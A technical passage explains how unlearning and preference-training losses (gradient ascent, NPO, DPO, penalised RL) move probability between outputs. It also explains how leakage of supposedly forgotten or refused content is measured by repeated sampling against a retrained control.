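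The three losses differ most clearly in how hard they push down the logit of a single unwanted token. These figures assume a one-token answer that the reference model gave a probability of 0.9, with a β of 1 for NPO and an α of 1 for the unlikelihood term:

| Token's current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood term | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
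| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that have already all but vanished. That is a poor use of effort, and the pushing also damages everything else that relies on the same weights. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. When they had a model forget 10% of TOFU's authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that stayed statistically indistinguishable from the retrained control while keeping most of its general ability. (The test compared one set of scores, so it falls well short of "any fair test".)

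However, when Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on the MUSE benchmark in *UNDIAL*, both models collapsed, though NPO took longer. Their learning rates were three to ten times higher than those of Zhang and colleagues, which may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a stable plateau. Dong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of a target to converge to, and their own loss supplies one. They subtract a constant γ from the unwanted token's logit in the original model, apply the softmax, and train the model to match the resulting distribution. The earlier three-token example, with its first logit lowered by 3, shows the effect of a γ of 3. This target fully specifies the minimum, including where the freed probability should go, though some of it may well go to a synonym.

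### Direct preference optimization

NPO is a cut-down version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a human or another model has preferred y_w to y_l. Its loss is

$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

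with σ again the logistic function. Deleting the preferred answer's term gives NPO, apart from a constant factor.

The loss depends on the two answers only through the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives each answer 0.10. One trained model gives the preferred answer 0.20 and the rejected one 0.02, while another gives them 0.001 and 0.0001. Both ratios are ten to one, so the loss is the same, but the second model puts 99.89% of its probability on answers that nobody compared. The preferred answer can therefore lose probability while the loss steadily falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

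DPO doesn't guarantee that the rejected answer becomes less likely, because its loss falls whenever the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. If the preferred answer's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.60 and the rejected answer's from 0.10 to 0.15, the loss would fall even though the rejected answer had become 50% more likely. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term by a factor slightly below one, which raises the preferred answer's probability but narrows the gap.

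Like NPO's loss, DPO's loss approaches zero but never reaches it, in this case as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows without limit. The weight on each pair also shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly by a good margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

In theory, DPO has a much stronger guarantee. If people's choices follow a standard statistical model of preference and the data cover all possible answers, the gaps between answers determine every probability, because the probabilities must sum to one. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different answers of 20 tokens. Any real dataset compares only a tiny fraction of them, so the probabilities of the others depend on how the network generalises.

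### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning the model writes answers and a grader gives each one a reward r. The grader may be a program or another model trained on human judgements. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe what happens if average reward is the whole objective. The best model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Every unwanted text does end up at zero, but so does nearly everything else, and in practice models lose fluency and variety. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for leaving the reference model. For one prompt, they maximise

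$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\right]$$

The second part is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the reference. Unlike the losses above, this objective has an optimum that anyone can write down:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The proof, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in full, is short. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

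$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the reference model cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,D(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence D is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the base policy "while exponentially tilting it by the reward".

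Suppose that on some prompt the reference model produces unwanted texts with a total probability of 0.20, and that the grader scores them one point below everything else. With β at 0.2, each unwanted text is multiplied by e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, relative to the others. The behaviour's probability becomes

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.0067}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.0067} \approx 0.0017$$

or about one answer in 600. The result is very sensitive to β:

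| β | Unwanted answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 31 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 600 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1.9 billion |

No combination of finite reward and positive β reduces the likelihood of unwanted text to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, and counts this as an advantage because it prevents collapse onto a few outputs. Korbak and colleagues note that a different target does reach zero. It multiplies the reference probability by 0 for forbidden texts and by 1 for the rest, then renormalises. Discarding forbidden samples and drawing again achieves this, but it filters the model's output without changing the model. A likelihood of one in 1.9 billion is close enough to zero for most purposes, so the lack of an exact zero is not the main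 weakness.

All the unwanted texts have the same reward, so the same factor multiplies all their probabilities and their relative odds don't change. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes the general point that the reference model's proportions are preserved within each reward level. For example, two unwanted answers with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 end up at about 0.00126 and 0.00042, still three to one. On the rare occasions when the optimal model explains how to pick a lock, it does so exactly as the reference model would have. This also applies partway through an answer. If every text with a certain opening is unwanted, the factor cancels, and the optimal model continues from that opening with the same probabilities as the reference model.

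A model at the exact optimum would therefore suppress the behaviour rather than remove it, since it could not reproduce those odds without retaining whatever produced them. But real training stops short of the optimum and puts little pressure on the model to preserve the odds. In the example above, a model whose unwanted answers had drifted 10 nats from the reference would score only 0.003 lower (0.2 × 0.0017 × 10), compared with a reward gap of 1. The mathematics shows that this objective doesn't require removal, but we can't tell from it what a particular network has kept.

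### Listed texts or the model's own output

Training is on-policy when the scored answers come from the current model ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model), and off-policy when they come from a fixed collection. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and the token-level form of unlikelihood training are off-policy because they score a fixed set of texts. DPO is normally off-policy too. Its pairs may begin as samples from the reference model, but they stay the same while the model changes. The usual reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, repeatedly draw answers from the current model or a slightly older copy and then update the model, as *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) explains.

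Unlikelihood training in its original form is now mainly of historical interest, though Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, still cite it for the general idea. Li and colleagues describe gradient ascent and NPO as widely used baselines that many later unlearning methods build on. One of these, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by a power of the token's own probability, so the push to lower that probability weakens as it falls, as in NPO. DPO, PPO and GRPO remain standard for preference and reward training, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most practical methods of this kind include a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

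On-policy training measures behaviour more directly. If the grader gives −1 to any unwanted answer and 0 to the rest, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = -P(B \mid x)$$

which is minus the behaviour probability, summed over every phrasing without anyone having to list them. In the lock-picking example, suppressing 50 of the 1,000 phrasings left the behaviour at 0.487. At the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning, with the same reward gap of 1 and β of 0.2, it would be 0.0067.

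That figure assumes a grader that recognises all 1,000 phrasings. If the grader misses one unwanted answer in twenty from the earlier model that misbehaves 20% of the time, the missed answers keep their full weight, and the behaviour's probability at the optimum is 1.4% instead of 0.17%. The grader would miss nearly nine-tenths of the unwanted answers that remain, so it would be a poor way to measure whether the training had worked.

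Training on sampled answers also becomes less effective as the behaviour gets rarer. When unwanted answers have a probability of 0.0017, about 42% of batches of 512 answers contain none, so those batches give the training nothing to penalise. Training on a list of unwanted texts avoids this problem because it can compute each text's likelihood, however small, which makes a list the better tool for a memorised password.

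Safety training by reinforcement learning may not fail in the same way as unlearning from a list. Wang and colleagues separated the part of each update that lowers likelihoods from the part that raises them, and measured whether the lowering part alone moved a model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. Under NPO it did so throughout training, but under DPO it did so only late in training and only on prompts from a different dataset. Under PPO and GRPO it mainly moved the model away from those answers, which they read as a sign that it keeps the model exploring alternatives. They measured this only in models of a few billion parameters.

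Neither approach guarantees anything about prompts outside the training set. Every one of these formulas takes an expectation over a chosen set of prompts, and Rafailov and colleagues state their optimum only for prompts in the dataset. On-policy sampling produces new answers to those prompts but no new prompts. If the set contains only plain English questions about locks, the model's response to a question in Welsh or a request inside a short story doesn't affect the objective. A model that has learned to refuse plain questions will also rarely begin a compliant answer during training, so the grader seldom scores the continuation of one.

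## Where does the probability go when a text is pushed down?

When one text loses probability, other texts must gain it. The lock-picking example assumed that each gains in proportion to the probability it already had. Gradient training instead often gives a more than proportional share to outputs that were already likely. In unlearning, those outputs may be rewordings of the text the developers wanted to remove.

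### One softmax step

Take a prompt with four possible outputs, A to D, which have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. Gradient ascent pushes down D by moving the logits in whichever direction lowers log p(D) fastest. For a target y and a step of size s, the changes are

$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

The step lowers the target's logit and raises every other output's logit in proportion to that output's probability, because raising a likely output's logit lowers the target's probability more than raising an unlikely one's by the same amount. With s at 1, the four logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.05 and −0.95. Multiplying each probability by e to the power of its change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.053 and 0.019, and dividing these by their total of 1.726 gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table shows the same step with A as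 the target.

| Output | Before | After a push on D | After a push on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.817 | 0.597 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.142 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.061 |

When the step pushes down D, only A, which was already the most likely, gains probability. A gains 0.117, three times what D loses, and the rest comes from B and C, which the step was not meant to suppress. If D's lost probability had been shared among the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, A would have reached only 0.729 and B would have risen slightly. Two more steps of the same size raise A to 0.956 and lower B to 0.037.

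Now suppose A is a paraphrase of D, while B and C are harmless. The first step cuts the listed text's likelihood by more than three-quarters, yet the total probability of unwanted output rises from 0.75 to about 0.83. A developer who measured only the listed text's likelihood would think the training was working.

For small steps, an output other than the target gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

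When D is the target, the right-hand side is 0.535 − 0.05 = 0.485. Only A exceeds this, so only A gains probability. When A is the target, the right-hand side is negative, so every other option gains. The effect is therefore worst when the target is already unlikely and another option is much more likely.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) named the shift in probability that follows when an output is pushed down the squeezing effect. They proved that, if only the model's last layer is trained, the output being pushed down always becomes less likely and the most likely other output always becomes more likely. What happens to the remaining outputs depends on the starting distribution. They illustrated this with a toy classifier that had 50 possible outputs. When all 50 were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others.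 When the classifier favoured a handful of outputs and they pushed down the most likely one, its probability went to the rest of the handful. When they pushed down an output that started at about one in 100,000, the most likely output gained a lot of probability and all the others fell, including the runners-up.

For a single token, the unlikelihood term and NPO move the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent, but their gradients shrink as the target becomes rare, so they squeeze the distribution less. Each real update moves the logits much less than in this example, but a training run makes many updates.

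### The missing probability in preference training

Ren and Sutherland were investigating a puzzle about DPO. They took 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, and trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-likelihood of many kinds of answer during training. These included the preferred and rejected answers, ChatGPT rewordings that kept either the meaning or only the form of the original, answers to unrelated questions, and scrambled sentences.

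DPO made the rejected answers less likely, as intended. It also made the preferred answers, the rewordings of both and the unrelated text less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, other text that wasn't measured must have become more likely.

To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in each preferred answer. The sum of the logarithms rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. For a 100-token answer, that would mean the top token's probability rose from about 0.32 to 0.53 on average. The model was therefore growing more confident in its top-ranked next tokens, whether or not they made a good answer. The sum isn't the likelihood of anything the model wrote, because the context at each position came from the preferred answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence is one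 reason models start repeating phrases after too much preference training.

Ren and Sutherland also tested whether the rejected answers' low starting probability caused this. Developers usually train a model on the preferred answers alone before DPO. They trained it on the rejected answers too, so that these were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The top-token figure then fell at the start of DPO instead of rising, and the other answers lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT favoured the new model's answers over the usual pipeline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%.

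This is better evidence than the falling curves, because the two DPO runs differed only in their starting model. It would be awkward as a safety method, since developers would first have to teach the model to produce the text they object to. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead weakened the push on answers that were already unlikely. Together with a gentler first stage of training, this improved a 72-billion-parameter model's image captions, but caption scores don't measure where the probability went.

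### When the preferred and rejected answers are alike

Squeezing can't fully explain why preferred answers lose probability under DPO. If each answer is a single token, both answers follow the same context, so the side effects on other logits cancel. The preferred token's logit rises and the rejected token's logit falls by the same amount. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token cannot lose probability in this case if the network's internal representation of the prompt is frozen. When they trained the whole network, however, the preferred token often lost probability.

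The test used three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and the answer was one token, such as "Yes" or "Never". After some ordinary training on such answers, each model went through 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. This was repeated with ten different prompts for each pair of tokens.

When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its largest drop. Nearly all of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as lower-case "yes", which is harmless. The result was more worrying when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Within five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs that trained stably. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when the answers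 that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, as "Yes" is when the preferred answer is "No".

The shift toward "Yes" didn't last, however. By step 25, the variant "no" had gained 0.90 in probability and "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers. In Gemma-2B, affirmative answers were among the top gainers in at most three of the ten runs. The reported drops are the largest between any two points in training, so they include some that were temporary. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at one stage but ended training well above where it began.

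A network computes each token's logit as the inner product of a vector h, which represents the prompt, and a vector W stored for that token. DPO on single tokens moves h in the direction of W(preferred) − W(rejected), so other tokens gain or lose according to how well their own vectors align with that difference.

Suppose the vectors have just two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, −0.5). Moving h one unit along it changes the logits as follows:

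- "Never" falls by 0.49.
- "No" falls by 0.20.
- "Yes" rises by 0.20.

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", and the DPO loss measures only that relative change. But "Never" is slightly more negative than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" also points slightly towards "Yes". The more meaning two answers share, the more cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and what remains may favour an unrelated or opposite answer.

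For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the vectors that the network computes on the way through each answer. Write h⁺ₖ for the vector just before the k-th token of the preferred answer, and h⁻ₖ for the same in the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. A high score means that the two answers look alike to the model. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more its preferred answers lost. In the group with the lowest scores the preferred answers gained. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the final vectors predicted the losses.

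### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues found that training two models to prefer refusals made them refuse unsafe prompts less often. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as better than compliance. After DPO on 85% of the prompts, the share of training prompts that Llama refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the held-out prompts were similar.

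No part of the training rewarded compliance over refusal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the preferred one, and the lost probability went to harmful answers. Refusals fell both when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals and when they trained only on pairs of compliant answers.

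Filtering the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, corrected for answer length, left about 18 pairs, and training on these increased refusals instead of reducing them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred answer's likelihood also prevented the drop, though it increased refusals less than filtering did. The filter mostly kept pairs that set a refusal against a compliant answer, so a developer could get much of the benefit without the score by discarding pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply.

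The experiment used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, so gentler training might do less damage. It still shows that sampling the training answers from the model itself does not prevent displacement. The model had just written the rejected answers, so they were not improbable, and the displacement happened because they were similar to the preferred answers.

### Forgotten text that returns as a paraphrase

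Unlearning methods such as gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of a text without specifying what should replace it. Li and colleagues examined where the probability goes in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned TOFU's invented authors and then had to forget 10% of them. When asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in, the original model replied that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model still answered "She mainly writes in English," even though the benchmark's probability score for the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the original had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20.

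Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning, because the scores indicate success while the fact is still in the model. This probably happens because NPO lowered the probability of "English" only after the words that precede it in the listed sentence. When the model starts with "She" instead of the author's name, the loss has not directly changed the probabilities of the words that follow.

The example is weak evidence on its own, because a model that had never heard of this author might also guess English. The comparison with a retrained control is therefore more important. Li and colleagues used beam search, a method for finding a model's most probable answers, to collect alternative answers from the original model. They sorted these into three bands (the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the rest) and had a language model rate how close each was in meaning to the original answer.

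The most likely band of answers was closest in meaning to the original. The NPO model's answers scored above the middle band and only slightly below the most likely one, and they were considerably closer to the original than the retrained control's answers. By this judge's ratings, then, the NPO model kept more than guessing would explain.

Early in training, both methods made the band of likeliest alternatives more probable. Under gradient ascent, this rise reversed as the model broke down into repeating words. NPO, which is gentler and more stable, kept these alternatives probable and so preserved the paraphrases.

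The four-output example reproduces this pattern. A, the listed text, starts with a probability of 0.70, and B, its paraphrase, starts at 0.20. After five steps that push down A, A is at 0.017 and B is at 0.92. C and D rise at first, but fall back to 0.03 each once B becomes the most likely output. The total probability of unwanted text, A plus B, rises from 0.90 to 0.94. Li and colleagues' remedy is to push down the model's likely alternatives along with the listed text.

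### Why rewordings fell in one study and rose in the other

These results seem to conflict. Ren and Sutherland found that rewordings of rejected answers became less likely, whereas Li and colleagues found that paraphrases that were already likely became more so. The studies used different losses, models and data. They also differed in how likely the target was at the start, how likely the rewording was, and how closely the model linked the two, all of which should matter according to the softmax calculation.

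The link needs adding to the calculation. Let k be the share of any change to the target's logit that carries over to a paraphrase's logit, and vice versa. At k = 0 the network treats them as unrelated, and at k = 1 they move together. For a small gradient-ascent step on a target y, a paraphrase q still gains as long as

$$k < \frac{p_q + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2}{1 - p_y - p_q\,(1 - 2p_y)}$$

If the top of the fraction is negative, the paraphrase loses even when the model sees no link at all. With the same four starting probabilities as before, the limits are:

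| Target's probability | Paraphrase's probability | The paraphrase gains if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | it always loses |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | it always loses |

Li and colleagues' experiment resembles the top row. Their model had practically memorised the target, and the paraphrases came from the model's own list of likely answers. Those paraphrases could have fallen along with the target only if they were almost perfectly linked to it. Ren and Sutherland's experiment resembles the bottom row. Their rejected answers came from a fixed dataset and the rewordings came from ChatGPT, so neither was likely to be among the model's most probable answers. Such rewordings would fall however they were related to the target, and the probability would go to outputs that nobody was tracking.

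So the conflict is probably only apparent. The target's starting probability and its link to its neighbours explain part of it, but the paraphrase's own starting probability matters just as much. A developer who checks unlearning with rewordings from another model could therefore see all of them become less likely while the unlearned model's own preferred paraphrase becomes more likely.

The calculation treats each answer as a single unit and leaves out the preferred answer in DPO, so it shows that the two findings are compatible but doesn't prove that this is why they differ. A direct test would apply one unlearning method to texts with a range of starting probabilities and track both the rewordings the model produces and ones from other sources.

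### How far the suppression spreads

The link between similar texts also helps developers, because pushing down one text lowers the probability of others like it. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, rewordings of rejected answers fell in probability faster than rewordings of preferred ones, although the model was trained on neither. Squeezing alone would not explain that difference. The rejected answers themselves still fell faster than their rewordings, so the effect on similar texts is weaker than the direct effect.

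In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one DPO step on a single pair of answers. The preferred answer gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and most other answers barely changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one gained noticeably. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many of the preferred answers lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarity between answers in different pairs, because pushing down one pair's rejected answer can also push down a similar preferred answer in another pair.

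The texts a network treats as similar may not be the ones developers consider similar. When Ren and Sutherland trained models on one answer at a time and measured the effect on others, ChatGPT's answers all strongly influenced one another, even when their meanings differed. In ordinary training on preferred answers, rewordings that kept the form usually had higher likelihood than those that kept the meaning. Suppression may therefore spread more readily to texts with the same style than to texts with the same content. That would be a problem for a developer who wants a model to stop explaining something, whatever the style.

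### When displacement does no harm

Developers have used DPO successfully for years to make models more helpful, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. If a model can phrase a good answer in twenty ways, it matters little if the one in the dataset loses probability to the other nineteen.

Squeezing can also reduce unlisted harmful text. Suppose output A in the first example is a polite refusal, D is the listed harmful text and C is an unlisted paraphrase of D. Pushing down D lowers the total probability of harmful text from 0.10 to 0.042, and C falls from 0.05 to 0.030 without any training on it. This happens mainly because the model already preferred to refuse. The result needn't involve any forgetting, since C's logit rose slightly and C became rarer because the refusal's logit rose more.

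For a single memorised secret, displacement is harmless if the probability goes to wrong answers or "I don't know", but harmful if it goes to the same phone number with different spacing. A developer can easily check this by reading the trained model's most likely answers, which would have revealed "She mainly writes in English". Reading only the top few would miss a behaviour spread over many unlikely answers.

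## Does the behaviour reappear when the model is sampled many times?

Because greedy decoding can hide an answer that sampling would turn up, some researchers test a model by drawing many samples for each prompt. When an unwanted answer has probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the unwanted answer to a prompt, 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of including it at least once, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 samples. A service that received the prompt a million times a day would give about 100 unwanted answers.

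Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

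A request counts if even one of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful, so these figures don't mean that harmful answers were common. They also depend on the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make 63% of the requests count. But with the same judge, only 17.9% of requests counted for Olmo, so false alarms could account for at most a quarter of Llama's 74.0%, unless the judge errs more often on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

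### Bounding a probability from samples

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate an upper limit on the probability that a model leaks. They sample many answers to one prompt, count the leaks and calculate the limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for proportions. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the probability of a leak on that prompt is below 0.29%, with 95% confidence. The limit after n clean samples is roughly 3/n, so getting it below one in a million takes about three million clean samples for each prompt.

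One study repeatedly sampled answers from a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the training appeared to have worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on leakage was above 10%. The study had no control model retrained without the books, but such a model would seldom guess a name like Hermione, so many of these leaks probably reflect remaining knowledge.

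### The most revealing of k answers

The Clopper–Pearson bound concerns the next answer, whereas somebody trying to extract a secret can ask again and again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore score a model by the most revealing of k answers. If S is a score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer reveals, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_k)\right]$$

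For a yes-or-no score on a single question, this is just 1 − (1 − p)^k. Generating k answers and taking the highest score would give the right value on average, but with a lot of noise. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead generate n = 200 answers per prompt and average the maximum over every possible choice of k of them. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

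If one of 200 answers leaks, the score at k = 128 is 0.64, because a random 128 of the 200 include the leak 64% of the time. This estimator is unbiased and less noisy than scoring a single batch of k answers. Across 25 repeats of the whole procedure on one unlearned model, the score at k = 128 had a standard deviation of less than 0.007.

They use the maximum because the average can hide the changes that sampling causes. After NPO, the model leaked on 19% of TOFU's forget questions under greedy decoding. Under sampling, it leaked in only 62% of its answers to the questions it had leaked on before, but also in 11% of its answers to the rest. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average rose only from 19.0% to 20.5%.

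They ran the test on three benchmarks. For TOFU, a classifier judged whether each answer implied the true one. For MUSE, which asks about BBC news stories, they measured word overlap with short reference answers. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. A rise with k is weak evidence of retained knowledge there, because a model guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. They therefore also had models answer WMDP questions in free text, which another model graded. Models trained with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the forget set, still leaked more as k grew.

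Leakage depended heavily on two sampling settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low value concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, raising top-p from 0.2 to 1 caused clear leakage even at a temperature of 0.2, while raising the temperature to 1 with top-p at 0.2 caused hardly any.

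The three-token example from the beginning, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, suggests why. A temperature of 0.2 cuts the second token's probability to 0.0067, which still gives it a 58% chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples. A top-p of 0.2 removes it. A company that controls these settings can therefore prevent many leaks without changing the model, but it loses that control once other people can run the weights themselves.

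A model often has to sample only one unlikely token to leak a secret. In one MUSE example, the secret was the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 0.18. Once it had written the 4, the probabilities of later tokens rose to 0.64 and then 0.86. These averages come from just two leaking answers, and the end of a price may be easy to guess, but they illustrate how training can make the start of an answer unlikely and leave the continuation almost intact.

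### The control leaks too

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Their TOFU results look different when compared with the retrained control, which was not trained on the authors the other models were meant to forget. These scores are for a temperature and top-p of 1, and the last column shows each score minus the control's at k = 128.

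| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 | +0.213 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| Retrained control | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 | 0 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 | −0.070 |

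The control has a leakage score of 0.622 despite having no information about these authors, because many of the answers are easy to guess. If a question about an author's genre has 20 equally plausible answers, a model that guesses at random will name the right one at least once in 128 tries 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 plausible answers, it will do so 12% of the time. The classifier's mistakes also accumulate. If it accepted one wrong answer in 200, it would accept at least one of 128 wrong answers 47% of the time.

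Only the excess over the control is evidence of remaining knowledge. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, applies the same rule when it tests whether forgotten content comes back. At k = 128, NPO removed about half of the original model's excess, and gradient difference removed about a fifth. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO that prioritises between forgetting and retaining instead of adding the two losses, shows no excess.

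The comparison with the control also shows that NPO's failure was already visible under greedy decoding, where NPO leaked on 19.0% of questions and the control on 8.3%. With one random sample per question, the gap was smaller, at 20.5% against 16.8%, and it widened again only as k, the number of samples per question, increased. On TOFU, greedy decoding ranked the methods much as sampling did, although it can miss leaks on particular questions.

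A score at a single k can also mislead. The score for LoUK, another unlearning method, starts far below the control's but rises faster, gaining 0.122 between k = 64 and k = 128 while the control gained 0.057. At that pace, LoUK would overtake the control by k = 256. BLUR-NPO gained almost the same amount as the control over that range, so BLUR-NPO's result looks more stable.

Even BLUR-NPO's result is an average over 400 questions, so the model might still retain a few authors' details and do worse than the control on the others. Only a question-by-question comparison would show this.

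The MUSE results are harder to interpret because the main table leaves out the control. At k = 128, NPO scored 0.94 and BLUR-NPO 0.79, against 0.97 for the original model. The control's score must be above zero, because in one of 64 samples it correctly answered that 669 will replace 666 as the number of the bus route to the Polish town of Hel.

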